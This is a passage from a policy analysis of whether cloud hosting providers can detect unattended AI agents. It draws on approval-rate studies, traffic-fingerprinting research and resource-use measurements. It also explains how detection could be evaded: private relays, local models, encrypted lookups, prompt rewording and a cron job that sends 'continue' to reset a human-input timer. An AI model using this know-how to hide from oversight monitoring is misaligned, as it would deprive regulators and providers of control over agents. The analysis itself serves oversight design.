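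Whether somebody could intervene depends on who receives the alert, who has permission to stop the machine, and who is awake. A provider can see from its access records who has permission. If the customer uses the provider's alarm service, the provider can also see that an alarm exists, but not whether anyone will answer it. This is unfortunate, because the ability to intervene is probably what a regulator should care about most. Anthropic argues that rules should focus on whether people are in a position to monitor and intervene, rather than require them to approve every action. The company sells agents and would find an approval rule inconvenient, but the evidence on approvals, discussed below, largely supports its argument.

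For the fifth meaning, a provider could keep a timer that restarts whenever someone signs in to the console or types over SSH. The timer would miss every instruction that arrived through a chat app or through an agent on a laptop. It would also restart for programs that use a person's login, including agents.

### How other fields define human absence

Office-automation companies already sell "attended" and "unattended" products. UiPath makes software robots that fill in forms and move data between programs. An employee starts an attended robot from a desktop, and it works under that employee's account with credentials the employee provides. It can't run while the screen is locked. An unattended robot normally starts from a trigger and should have its own robot account. Customers license it by the number of simultaneous runs instead of by user. In UiPath's example, an attended robot fills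 in and submits an expense report, and an unattended robot approves any report below a certain amount.

UiPath's conditions don't measure whether anyone is paying attention. An employee can start an attended robot and look away, provided the screen stays unlocked. UiPath chose conditions that its own software can enforce, and they serve a security purpose. If an attended robot had permission to approve expenses, its user could pause it after it had logged in and approve any report. The distinction works because UiPath makes the robot, the program that launches it and the licence system. A hosting provider controls none of these when a customer brings its own agent.

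Financial rules define algorithmic trading partly by limited human involvement. MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities trading, defines it as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, with "limited or no human intervention". The British regulator uses the same definition in the FCA Handbook's *algorithmic trading* entry. Both exclude systems that only route orders to a trading venue, confirm them, or process them without determining any parameter.

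ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's securities regulator, applies this definition even when a trader has to authorise each order, because the algorithm has still determined the price or the quantity. An earlier, more detailed EU rule was similarly broad. Better Regulation's *Article 18 Algorithmic trading* reproduces the version that Britain kept after leaving the EU, under which a system has "no or limited human intervention" if it makes decisions at any stage of initiating, generating, routing or executing orders.

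The phrase about human intervention therefore narrows the definition very little, and most of the narrowing comes from the exclusions. The definition excludes simple routers but covers "smart" routers that also determine other parameters of the order. It also excludes algorithms that only tell a trader about an opportunity, as long as the execution isn't algorithmic.

This wording lets a financial supervisor settle the question by examining the software, without asking where the trader was sitting. It is also broad, and ESMA remarks that professional trading without algorithms is now an exception. Applied to AI agents, the same approach would cover a supervised coding agent, because the model chose the command and the developer only approved it. Legislators who want to exempt supervised agents would therefore need to change the wording.

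A narrower category in the same law, *high-frequency algorithmic trading technique*, may be a better model. Under the FCA Handbook's definition, the system must act on individual orders without human intervention, use infrastructure designed to minimise delays, such as computers placed close to the exchange's own, and send messages at a high rate during the day. A trading venue can observe the last two conditions from outside.

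MiFID II requires a firm that gives clients direct electronic access to a trading venue to ensure that those clients comply with the rules. This is roughly equivalent to a duty on hosting providers. However, such a firm can check orders because they have a standard form, whereas a hosting provider mostly carries encrypted traffic of every kind.

The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), takes nearly the opposite approach to MiFID II. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Because of the word "solely", the article doesn't apply if a bank employee reads a computer's recommendation and then decides on a loan. This gives companies an incentive to put someone at the end of the process who clicks "confirm" on everything.

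European data protection authorities anticipated this in guidelines finalised in 2018. They said that human involvement has to be meaningful, and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score, even though the lender makes the final choice.

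Article 22 thus protects real human judgment, which is arguably also the aim of a duty on unattended agents. But someone has to investigate whether the judgment was real by finding out how long the reviewer spent on each case, what information they had, and how often they disagreed with the computer. A privacy regulator can do that after a complaint about a particular decision, but a hosting provider would have to do it continuously for every workload, mostly without access to the reviewer.

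### How much attention an approval involves

People who use coding agents often approve the agents' requests without really checking them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Most of these requests are probably for harmless commands, so the high approval rate is weak evidence by itself. The same announcement describes an experiment that gives stronger evidence, in which Anthropic replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of the 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

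The testers had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing these requests with an automated check. Still, independent research points the same way. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about seven kinds of action, such as running destructive commands or reading files that contain passwords. 64% of the developers said they often approved at least one kind without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, so care with code didn't reliably carry over to commands.

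Developers interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. The study concludes that repeated approvals may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust.

People also watch agents without approving anything. In Anthropic's February data, newer users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Yet the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work an agent does from a human message until it stops.) Wu and colleagues found that 57% of the developers they studied watched the agent's output and stepped in when necessary.

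A rule based on approvals would therefore misclassify many people. It would count the tester who approved a dangerous command as a supervisor, and it would count an agent as unattended even while an experienced developer read every line of its output. The latter mistake is becoming more common. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions in June 2026 began with permission requests switched off. Since 14 August, new sessions on several of its plans have defaulted to an automated check that allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. Under the second meaning, all of those sessions would be largely unattended, wherever the developer was.

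### What time limit the data would support

A limit on the time since the last human input looks more objective, and there are now several measurements of how long coding agents work by themselves. *AI Agent Autonomy*, by Jellyfish Research, uses data from companies that run Claude Code, including figures from March and April 2026. The table compares its results with those of Anthropic and of Zhu and colleagues. One run in a hundred is longer than the 99th percentile, and one in a thousand is longer than the 99.9th.

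| Source | What it measured | Median | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Code turns, late 2025 to early 2026 | 45 seconds | Not given | Over 45 minutes at its peak |
| Zhu and colleagues | Claude Code and Codex, September 2025 to June 2026 | 38 seconds | 44 minutes | Not given |
| Jellyfish Research | Claude Code, 2026 | 1 minute | 27 minutes | 94 minutes |

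These figures mostly describe developers working interactively with a coding agent. They can show how often a time limit would flag someone who is working normally, but not how many unattended agents it would find, because agents that run in CI or on a schedule are mostly missing from the data.

A five-minute limit would be far too short. In the data from Zhu and colleagues, the agent took over six minutes on more than one request in ten, and the developer may well have been at the desk the whole time. Over 99% of runs in all three datasets would fall within a one-hour limit, so the data support a limit of about an hour if the aim is to leave ordinary interactive work alone.

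But an hour is a long time for an agent. Zhu and colleagues found that an average request involved 10.8 tool calls and took 4.3 minutes, which comes to about 150 tool calls an hour. The coding agent in CI would often finish before the limit. The clock would also have to run from the last human message, because the personal agent may work for only a minute each time it wakes. If the clock restarted with every run, it would never reach an hour, even if the agent's owner had been on holiday for two weeks.

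A simple clock would flag the supervised coding agent when its developer went home, even though the agent was only waiting for approval. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) examined 35,037 sessions of a coding agent over 24 hours and found that the median session spent only 20% of its lifetime executing anything. Most pauses lasted between one and ten minutes, but some continued overnight, and the agent's rented environment stayed allocated throughout. Zhu and colleagues found that one human reply in ten took more than 20 minutes and one in a hundred took almost 14 hours. The clock should therefore count only the time in which the agent acts. From outside, a provider can see that a machine is idle, but not whether it is waiting for a person, another agent or a slow website.

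Long runs are also a poor sign of independent work. Jellyfish Research looked at a few of the longest and found one agent that had spent over three hours waiting for a CI process and another that only checked something every ten minutes, much like a cron job. It also reports that humans had little involvement in 83% of the longest turns, but this follows partly from its definition of a turn as the stretch between two human inputs.

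Estimates of task size don't measure how long an agent ran. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reported that 25.6% of a sample of Codex users had delegated work that a model estimated would take a person more than eight hours. The agent may have finished that work in a fraction of the time.

Any fixed limit would also need regular revision. In Anthropic's data, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat as many new users arrived.

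The hardest part may be establishing that an input came from a human. METR's *exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) examined Claude Code transcripts from seven of the research group's staff. When a user had one agent start another, the first agent's instructions could look identical in the transcript to messages typed by a person. METR had the full text of the conversations, whereas a hosting provider would usually have to rely on the customer's software to report the last human message. A customer who wanted to avoid the duty could write a cron job that sends the agent "continue" every fifty minutes.

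## Calls to a language model as a signal

A hosting provider can rarely tell whether anyone is supervising a workload, so a duty concerning unattended agents depends largely on whether the provider can recognise agents. The obvious sign is a call to a language model, because every agent needs a model, while the nightly backup (1), the plain CI pipeline (2) and the forecasting system (3) never call one. A provider that could see all model calls could rule out most of the ordinary software in its data centres. It would then only have to distinguish agents from programs that call a model for some other reason.

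### Attributing a connection to a model

Suppose the coding agent in CI (6) sends a request to a model endpoint. Encryption hides the request, but the connection can leave four kinds of evidence:

1. **The name lookup.** The program knows the endpoint by name and has to ask a name server for the matching numerical address. The hosting provider can log the lookup if it runs that server.
2. **The server name.** One address may serve many websites, so a program that opens an encrypted connection normally begins by sending the name of the site it wants, in plain text. The provider can read the name if it inspects the first packets of each connection. Ordinary traffic records, which list only addresses, times and volumes, don't include it.
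3. **The address.** A few model providers publish address ranges that they use only for their models. Anthropic is one of them, and a connection to its range identifies the service even if nobody saw the name.
4. **The bill.** Some hosting providers also sell access to language models, as Amazon does through Bedrock and Microsoft through Azure OpenAI. They charge by the token (a word or a piece of one), so they record which account called which model and how much text went in and out.

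The customer's bill is the best evidence because it involves no guesswork, but it covers only the models that the hosting provider sells. To detect calls to other models, the provider has to compare its logs with a list of names and addresses. The list that Canale and Soulis compiled for their detector has 184 entries, of which only 50 belong to model providers such as OpenAI and Mistral. The others include 29 platforms that run open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download), 25 resellers and 24 developer tools. Eight entries also serve traffic unrelated to AI, so a connection to one of them is weak evidence of a call to a model.

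Lists like this need constant maintenance. An earlier version of this one omitted Anthropic's IPv6 address range, which Anthropic documents. Microsoft sells a product that compares traffic logs with a catalogue of more than 31,000 cloud applications, but Canale and Soulis note that even this product can't discover an application that isn't in the catalogue.

### Routes that break the attribution

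Many model providers put their endpoints behind a content-delivery network that unrelated services share. The address is then very weak evidence of a call to a model, so the detector has to rely on the domain name. Canale and Soulis tested how long a detector could use the name on a Windows laptop, reading it from the machine's temporary record of recent lookups. In each of three runs, synthetic agents each held a connection open to one of four such providers while the detector scanned every 15 seconds for six minutes. Every agent stayed connected to the end, but the detector attributed the connection in only 168 of 288 scans, and never after 295 seconds. OpenAI's lookups expire after a minute at most, and in one run the detector never recognised the OpenAI connection.

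A hosting provider should do better than this, because it can store every lookup that passes through its name service and match it with the connection that opens a moment later, however long that connection lasts. The expiry problem mainly affects detectors that check a machine only occasionally.

The Encrypted Client Hello extension, now a published standard, hides the server name that programs used to send in plain text. According to the standard, this isn't enough to conceal a server if an observer can still see the name lookup or recognise the address. But if a customer also sends its lookups to an outside name service over an encrypted connection, and the model is behind a shared delivery network, the hosting provider sees only an encrypted connection to that network.

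If a program goes through a reseller such as OpenRouter, an observer can't tell which model it is using. But a duty on agents doesn't depend on which model they use, and a well-known reseller is easy to add to the list.

**Gateways.** Many companies send all their model calls through a gateway, a machine of their own that keeps the access keys, enforces spending limits and logs requests. The hosting provider sees the gateway calling a model. The document-sorting job (4), the chatbot (5) and the personal agent (7) may all be using the gateway, but each connects only to an internal address. The provider might work out which workloads use the gateway from traffic between the customer's machines, but it would first have to realise that one of those machines is a gateway.

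**Private relays.** A relay forwards requests to a model, and its address may not be on any list. When Canale and Soulis wrote a relay's address directly into an agent's code, their detector missed the agent, even though both were running on the same machine. The detector found an agent whose relay address was in a standard setting, but only by reading the settings of running programs. A hosting provider couldn't read those settings from outside the customer's server.

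**Models on the same machine.** An agent that runs its model locally, in a program such as Ollama, makes no outside model calls, though the provider might notice the customer downloading the model. Canale and Soulis's list has two entries for download sites, but one is Hugging Face, which also hosts datasets and much else. A customer can also start a server from a disk image that already contains the model, or run the model on a second rented machine and connect the two privately. A large model needs a lot of computing power, which the provider can measure, but plenty of other software needs a lot too.

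Sometimes a rented server makes no model calls because the agent's loop runs on another machine. When the supervised coding agent (8) runs on a developer's laptop, the laptop calls the model and the rented server only receives commands, as Modal's machines did in the July incident.

### What the size and timing of packets reveal

If a provider can't identify a connection by name or address, it might still learn something from the sizes and timing of the packets. A model generates its reply one token at a time, and chat services usually send each token as soon as it is ready so that the user can start reading. An observer sees a long series of small packets whose sizes depend on the lengths of the words. Weiss and colleagues, cited by Canale and Soulis, used those lengths to reconstruct 27% of an assistant's replies and infer the topic of 53%. Services have since begun to group tokens and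 pad packets to standard sizes, but the classifier in *Whisper Leak* (2025) still inferred the topic of a prompt from packet sizes and the gaps between packets, including where services group tokens.

The timing of a streamed reply might help detect model calls that go through private relays. A relay changes the endpoint's name and address, but a simple one would probably leave the timing mostly unchanged. However, a program can request the whole reply at once, which removes the timing pattern, and a program with no human reader has little reason to stream. The published studies don't test this use. They mostly start with traffic known to involve a model and try to learn more about it.

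Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, built a classifier called AgentPrint to identify which of 50 popular custom versions of ChatGPT (GPTs) a person was using. They wrote 150 prompts for each GPT, had an automated browser send them, and kept 7,311 recordings of the encrypted traffic. They divided each recording into 1,800 time slices, counted the packets and bytes sent in each direction during each slice, and trained a neural network on the counts.

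AgentPrint reached a macro F1 score of 0.866, which is the average of the F1 scores that Zhang and colleagues calculated for each of the 50 GPTs. An F1 score combines precision (P), the share of the classifier's labels that are right, and recall (R), the share of the real traces that it finds, using the formula 2PR/(P + R). Suppose a test contains 110 traces of one GPT, and the classifier puts that GPT's label on 100 traces, 90 of them correctly. Its precision is 90/100, or 0.90, and its recall is 90/110, or about 0.82, which gives an F1 score of about 0.86.

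The score fell only slightly, to 0.848, when Zhang and colleagues added traces from 166 GPTs that the classifier hadn't learned to recognise. Those were still GPTs, so this test doesn't show how the classifier would label a backup. They also assume that the observer already knows when a user is talking to the service, for instance from its addresses. AgentPrint needs this information, which a hosting provider may not have.

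The traffic also differs from the mixture that a hosting provider would see from a server running an agent. It ran between a browser and ChatGPT, while the GPTs and their tools ran on OpenAI's side. The score was 0.824 using only the connection to ChatGPT and 0.866 with the browser's other traffic included, such as pages that it opened from links in the replies.

**Which model, and what is it doing?** The largest of these studies is Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*. They sent 60 prompts to each of ten models, 100 times each, which gave 60,000 exchanges. They also recorded 2,838 runs in which teams of two to five agents worked on a shared task. Classifiers then had to answer three questions using only the size, direction and timing of packets:

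- Which of the ten models produced the reply? The classifier scored 97.7% in balanced accuracy, the average of the recall for each model. Guessing would score 10%.
- Which of six kinds of prompt did the user send, such as a request for code or for a summary? The headline figure is 76.7%. On prompts that the classifier had never seen, using only the traffic from the model to the user, it was 67.4%.
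- Which of ten kinds of task was the team of agents working on? The best result was 90.7%.

Pouryousef and colleagues ran the models on their own server, although their title mentions cloud services, and all the teams of agents used the same small model. The results also depended on how the teams were organised, which was either with a central planner or with every agent talking to every other. A classifier was right 83% of the time on the arrangement it had trained on, but only 52% on the other. That is still far above the 10% expected from guessing, but a hosting provider's customers will organise their agents in many more than two ways.

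*ANT* comes closest to a hosting provider's view. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran agents on cloud servers in several regions and recorded 3,114 runs along with the agents' own logs. In one example, Claude Code searches the web and then fetches a page. The search mainly produces traffic with the model's servers, because those servers do the searching. Fetching the page adds a name lookup and a download from another site. An outside observer can therefore see some of an agent's switching between model and tools.

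Li and colleagues tested 13 existing classifiers on three tasks. All 13 were at least 90% accurate at judging whether a run was malicious, but 189 of the 209 test runs were benign, so a classifier that called every run benign would have scored 90.4%. One of the 13 got that same score and found only 15% of the malicious runs. The highest accuracy was 72.7% for sorting runs into five broad scenarios, such as answering questions or operating an application, and 46.2% for sorting individual steps into 47 kinds of action.

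Eight of the classifiers did better on the five scenarios, by an average of 5.6 percentage points, when they saw only the calls to the model. Li and colleagues had separated those calls from the other traffic beforehand, which a hosting provider could do only if it had already attributed them.

Identifying agents that visit websites is a related problem. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) compared six web-browsing agents by their request timing, network signals and browser behaviour. Timing depended more on how a company had designed its system than on the type of agent. If that also holds for agents on servers, a classifier might need separate training for each new product.

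| Study | What the classifier had to decide | Best headline result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Which of 50 custom GPTs? | Macro F1 of 0.866 |
| Pouryousef and colleagues | Which of 10 models? | 97.7% balanced accuracy |
| Pouryousef and colleagues | Which of 6 kinds of prompt? | 76.7% accuracy |
| Pouryousef and colleagues | Which of 10 team tasks? | 90.7% accuracy |
| Li and colleagues | Malicious or benign? | 98.1% accuracy |
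| Li and colleagues | Which of 5 scenarios? | 72.7% accuracy |
| Li and colleagues | Which of 47 kinds of action? | 46.2% accuracy |

None of these tests included ordinary automation, such as a cron job or a CI pipeline. The classifiers chose only among agents, models or tasks, so their scores don't measure how often a hosting provider would mistake a build for an agent. Canale and Soulis tested ordinary programs alongside agents, but they used rules about what each program connects to and which other programs it starts. They leave a detector based on timing and volume, tested on real agents and real automation, for future work. I expect such a detector would do better than chance, since streamed replies look unusual, but nobody has published the error rate that a legislator would need.

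### Programs that call a model without being agents

Even if every call to a language model were correctly traced to the program that made it, many of the programs flagged wouldn't be agents. Counting the calls wouldn't help tell them apart. The personal agent wakes 48 times a day, so at five calls each time it would make 87,600 calls in a year, fewer than the document-sorting job makes in one night.

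A busy shop's support chatbot may call a model thousands of times an hour, and if it has no tools, it only shows the replies to customers. Companies also use models to translate product descriptions, summarise error logs and moderate comments. These programs use the same endpoints as agents, often through the same software libraries.

Canale and Soulis tested their detector on a small program of this kind, which repeatedly contacted Anthropic's model service and had no tools. The detector flagged it in every run, with enough confidence to trigger a warning to the user. That was reasonable for their purpose, because an employer looking for unapproved AI wants to know about any use of a model. They count the program as an "AI component" and leave it out when they calculate how well the detector finds agents. If a duty applied only to agents, flagging this program would be a false positive.

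### Features of the calls that could separate an agent

The way a program uses a model is more informative than how often it does. Three features of the calls could help.

**Growing context.** An agent normally sends the model its whole history on every turn, so its requests get longer. If the instructions and tool descriptions take 10,000 tokens and each turn adds 2,000, the twentieth request is 48,000 tokens long. Requests from an automated job that sorts documents vary with the length of the documents but show no such trend.

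*Characterizing AI Service Traffic for 6G* (Bouazizi, 2026) reports measurements made for a mobile-network standards group. One personal assistant agent received instructions averaging 144 bytes but sent about 176,000 bytes over the internet on each turn, because its requests to the model also included the accumulated context, the standing instructions and the definitions of its tools. It received about twice as much as it sent, so a rule that looked for more uploading than downloading would have missed it. The rule would instead have flagged programs that upload videos for a model to analyse, which sent about 300 times as much as they received.

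A chatbot also resends the conversation with each new message, so growing context does not distinguish an agent from a chatbot. An agent's requests may come faster, since most tool calls take less time to run than a customer takes to type. But a chatbot's server handles many conversations at once, and an outside observer sees their requests mixed together. Pouryousef and colleagues assume that the observer can separate one exchange from the next, which would be hard on a busy server. Bouazizi adds that if the model's servers stored the history, programs could send less of it, and the growth might disappear from the traffic.

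Like an agent, the sorting job alternates between calling the model and acting. But it repeats the same action, whereas an agent might run a test, then open a file, then download a library. A detector would have to measure how much the actions vary, and it would need evidence from outside the model traffic to see most of them.

**Tool descriptions.** A request from an agent usually includes a list of tools that the model may use. This is a better sign than the other two, but it isn't conclusive. Developers sometimes define a tool that does nothing, to make the model return its answer in a fixed format, and a sorting job might well do this. An agent can also describe its tools in ordinary text, outside the part of the request meant for them. The most reliable sign is the agent loop itself, a series of requests in which the result of one tool call goes back to the model and the model then asks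 for another.

The company best placed to see all this is the model provider:

| Feature | Model provider | Hosting provider that also sells the model | Hosting provider, outside model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing context | Yes | Yes, from the token counts | Roughly, from the volume sent |
| Alternation of call and action | Yes, if it can link the requests | The same, if it reads the requests | Partly, from network and processor activity |
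| Tool descriptions | Yes | Only if it reads the requests | No |

The token counts in the middle column deserve more attention than they get, because few other signals intrude so little on privacy. A hosting provider that sells a model can see from its billing data that an account's requests are growing in steps, without reading any of them. The provider would still confuse agents with chatbots, and customers who disliked the monitoring could buy their models elsewhere.

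The model provider can read the requests but knows little about the computer that sent them. It sees an internet address, which many machines in a data centre may share, or the address of a gateway or reseller. It may also, like Anthropic, have no reliable way to link requests into sessions. The hosting provider knows which customer rents which machine but can't read the requests. Unless one company provides both services, the two providers would usually have to share records to connect an agent's loop to a particular rented server.

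### Evasion

A customer can hide model calls fairly easily, because each of the routes described above also has legitimate uses and some require only a change of settings. Hiding the shape of the traffic is harder but possible. Pouryousef and colleagues found that rewording prompts without changing their meaning cut the accuracy of model identification from 93.2% to 69.5%. Stronger measures include padding, grouping and delaying packets, which slow the traffic somewhat and use more bandwidth.

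Model providers have good reasons to adopt these measures themselves. Zhang and colleagues treat traffic analysis as an attack on users, since someone who recognises a medical agent in a person's traffic learns something about that person's health. They recommend technical defences and want service providers to be required to disclose the risk. If model providers follow this advice, a detector based on packet sizes and timing will become less accurate even when no customer is trying to evade it.

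## Tool use and resource patterns

A customer can hide an agent's calls to a language model, or run the agent's loop on another machine, but the agent's commands still run on the rented server. These commands use processor time and memory, which hosting providers already measure. If agents used these resources differently from other software, a provider might recognise them from these measurements.

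### What a coding agent uses, second by second

The most detailed measurements come from Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCgroup*. They wanted to help cloud companies fit more agents onto one machine, not to detect agents. They ran Claude Code 144 times on problems from real software projects, each time in its own container, and recorded processor and memory use every second. In 111 runs the agent used GLM-4.7-Flash, running on a graphics processor (GPU) in the same machine. In the other 33, which repeated some of the same tasks, it called Claude Haiku 4.5 over the network.

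The median run took 8.1 minutes. On average, the agent spent 40–45% of the time waiting for the model and 13–24% running tools. Preparing the container and starting the agent took the rest. This start-up was long mostly because of how the container software handled very large disk images, so another set-up might start much faster.

An agent that mostly waits needs little processing power. On a 24-core machine, average use was 13.2% of one core with Haiku and 7.6% with GLM. The agent program itself used a steady 185 MB or so of memory. Commands such as test runs raised the total to between 500 MB and 2 GB for one or two seconds, after which it fell back to the baseline.

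Large memory bursts were a fairly good sign that the Haiku agent was using a tool. Tool calls took up 28.5% of the sampled time but contained 98.5% of the memory bursts above 300 MB. The link was weaker for GLM, whose tool calls took up 35.8% of the time and contained 67.3% of the bursts. Processor bursts were a much worse sign. Only 30.2% of GLM's came during tool calls, less than the 35.8% expected if they had occurred at random. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the model running on the same machine.

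In the same study, an agent ran one task three times. The runs took 402, 222 and 259 seconds, and the agent found a different solution each time, whereas a nightly backup would use the same method every night. But this is only one task, and the run times of ordinary programs also vary from day to day.

### The comparison with other cloud workloads

Zheng and colleagues compare their agents with functions (often called serverless functions), batch jobs and microservices, which are small programs that run continuously and together make up a larger application. These are the most useful rows:

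| | Serverless functions | Microservices | Batch jobs | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 100 ms to 2 s | Long-running | Minutes to hours | 5 to 11 minutes |
| Memory | 128–512 MB | Steady, about 1 GB | Grows with the data | 185 MB at rest, peaks of 2–4 GB |
| Peak memory divided by average | About 1.5 | 2 to 3 | About 1 | 15.4 |
| Processor use | Brief spike | 10–40% | 80–100% | About 8–13% on average, peaks above 175% |
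| Same behaviour each time | Yes | Mostly | Yes | No |
| Pattern | Flat | Steady, with a daily cycle | Steady rise | Short bursts between quiet periods |

The peak-to-average memory ratio of 15.4, which looks like the clearest difference, comes from a single task, the most extreme of the 144 runs. The agent was working on a medical-imaging library, and its memory use peaked at 4,060 MB against an average of 264 MB. The other columns show typical values from studies of Microsoft's and Google's clouds published between 2015 and 2020. A typical ratio for agents would be a fairer comparison.

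A later study suggests that the ratio of peak to average memory would be far lower. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Not All AI Agents Are Equal*, found that peak memory in coding tasks was two to four times the average, about the same as for microservices. They measured only the containers in which the tools ran. Adding the agent program's steady 185 MB to both the peak and the average would lower the ratio further.

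The alternation of bursts and quiet periods is better supported because it also appears in commercial use. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes the sandboxes in which the Chinese company DeepSeek trains its models to act as agents. A week of data from early 2026 shows short bursts of processor use separated by waits for the model's next action, while each sandbox keeps its memory and files throughout. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) reports similarly spiky use in over 100 sandboxes on a commercial platform. These ran OpenClaw-style personal agents, much like the seventh test workload. In the study's controlled runs, the processor was idle more than 80% of the time.

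A provider may not see the bursts as clearly as these researchers did. A provider that runs customers' containers directly can track each container's memory use through its own operating system, but one that rents out virtual servers mainly knows how much memory it has assigned to each. The customer's operating system often holds on to memory that a program has released, so the provider may never see a burst end.

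Providers also tend to keep readings for each minute rather than each second. A one-second jump from 185 MB to 2 GB raises a one-minute average by only about 30 MB. A provider could record each minute's highest value instead, but that wouldn't show whether the burst lasted one second or fifty.

### Agents that answer questions or search the web

Choi and colleagues measured three kinds of agent on a rented Azure server, with Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the model. One answered questions by looking up passages in a local copy of Wikipedia, one searched the web, and one wrote code. The first three rows describe an average request.

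| | Local question answering | Web search | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time spent running local tools | 62% | 10.5% | 39% |
| Processor use, as a share of one core | 86% | 14% | 22% |
| Memory | Up to 98 GB | About 13 GB | 2–73 MB |
| Peak memory divided by average | About 1 | About 1 | 2 to 4 |

The memory bursts don't appear outside coding tasks. The question-answering agent keeps its whole search index in memory, so its memory use is very high and nearly constant. From outside, it would look like a database server. The web-search agent spends about half its time waiting for other companies' websites and services, as many ordinary programs do.

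Part of the difference comes from how developers arrange the containers. Each coding request had its own container, which started nearly empty. The other two kinds of agent used one shared container for all requests, with its index or software libraries already loaded. On a busy service, many requests would overlap in the shared container, and any rhythm in a single agent's activity would be hard to pick out.

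The bursts therefore depend on the commands rather than on the model that chose them. Zheng and colleagues found that Git operations added 13.5 MB of memory on average, and the largest 5% of test runs with Haiku added more than 518 MB. The number of exchanges with the model had almost no correlation with peak memory. A test suite needs the same memory whether an agent, a developer or a cron job starts it. This is a serious problem for detection because CI systems constantly run test suites.

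### A CI pipeline and a coding agent side by side

The comparison with other cloud workloads omits continuous integration (CI), which also runs tests. Tests took 73.3% of the Haiku agent's shell command time and 44.5% of the GLM agent's. Testing and building account for over 91% of computing in GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI service, according to *Automation and Reuse Practices in GitHub Actions Workflows* (2026).

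*Environmental Impact of CI/CD Pipelines* (2025), a study of GitHub Actions' carbon footprint, provides partial data on the resource use of ordinary automated workloads. It re-ran workflows from 1,463 public projects and measured their resource use. GitHub gives each job a virtual machine with four processors, and the average job kept 1.51 of them busy and used 1.78 GB of memory.

The timeline below compares the plain CI pipeline (2) with the coding agent in CI (6) on identical machines. The order of events and all clock times are illustrative. The measured figures are the pipeline's 1.5 processors and the agent's 185 MB, half-second file operations, average of four to six seconds per shell command, memory burst size and total time of about eight minutes.

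| Time | Plain CI pipeline (2) | Coding agent in CI (6) |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00–1:00 | Downloads the code and its libraries | Does the same |
| 1:00–1:05 | Starts the full test suite, with about 1.5 processors busy | Starts the agent program, which takes about 185 MB |
| 1:05–1:15 | Tests continue | Waits for the model, with the processors almost idle |
| 1:15–1:16 | Tests continue | Opens a file, in under half a second |
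| 1:16–1:26 | Tests continue | Waits for the model |
| 1:26–1:31 | Tests continue | Runs the one failing test, and memory jumps to 500 MB for a second or two |
| 1:31–3:00 | Tests finish, and the service deletes the machine | Edits the code and tests again, with waits in between |
| 3:00–6:00 | Nothing | Repeats this until the test passes |
| 6:00–8:00 | Nothing | Runs the full test suite, with about 1.5 processors busy |

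In this example, a provider with readings for every second could probably tell the agent from the pipeline, because the agent repeatedly stops for about ten seconds and the pipeline never does. These pauses come after the first minute, when the two look the same, and before the agent's last two minutes, which repeat what the pipeline did earlier.

On average, the CI jobs also kept more than eleven times as many processors busy as the Haiku agent did. This is the best evidence for the signal, although the two studies used different projects, and the CI figures cover a whole virtual machine while the agent's cover only a container.

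But an average doesn't show how many ordinary pipelines are as idle as an agent, and the carbon study probably left out many of the most idle ones because it couldn't re-run workflows that needed passwords or keys. Those workflows log in to other services, for instance to install a new version of a website and wait for it to respond. Like an agent, such a pipeline works for a few seconds, waits, and works again.

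An agent can also look like a busy pipeline. If the project's full test suite takes four minutes and the agent runs it after every edit, its activity will be long stretches of testing separated by short waits for the model.

Repetition may be a better clue than idleness. In 28 of the 33 Haiku runs and 108 of the 111 GLM runs, the agent ran the same test command at least three times in a row, and one agent did so 56 times. CI services repeat tests too, but often on separate machines. In an example from the carbon study, developers test a Java tool with two versions of Java, five compiler versions and three operating systems, and GitHub creates a separate job for each of the 30 combinations.

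To use this clue, a provider would have to know that several bursts came from the same command, but from outside the machine it can see only that they were similar in size and length. Many developers also set their test software to rerun failed tests automatically, because some tests fail at random. None of these studies trained a classifier on agents and CI jobs together, so none of these clues has a measured error rate.

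### When the agent is part of the pipeline

Unattended AI agents often run as part of ordinary automated workloads. GitHub launched its own coding agent in 2025 on top of GitHub Actions, so the agent works on the same kind of temporary machine as an ordinary build. A developer can also add someone else's agent to an existing pipeline with one more line in the GitHub workflow file, since each step in the file is either a ready-made action or a shell command.

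A company's pipeline might build the software, run the tests and call a coding agent only if a test fails. Most runs would be ordinary automation, but when a test failed, the pipeline would contain an agent for perhaps six minutes, with a model choosing each command. A duty that applied to the whole workload would cover the pipeline permanently because of a step that rarely runs. If the duty applied only while the agent was running, the provider would have to detect the agent within minutes, before the temporary machine was deleted.

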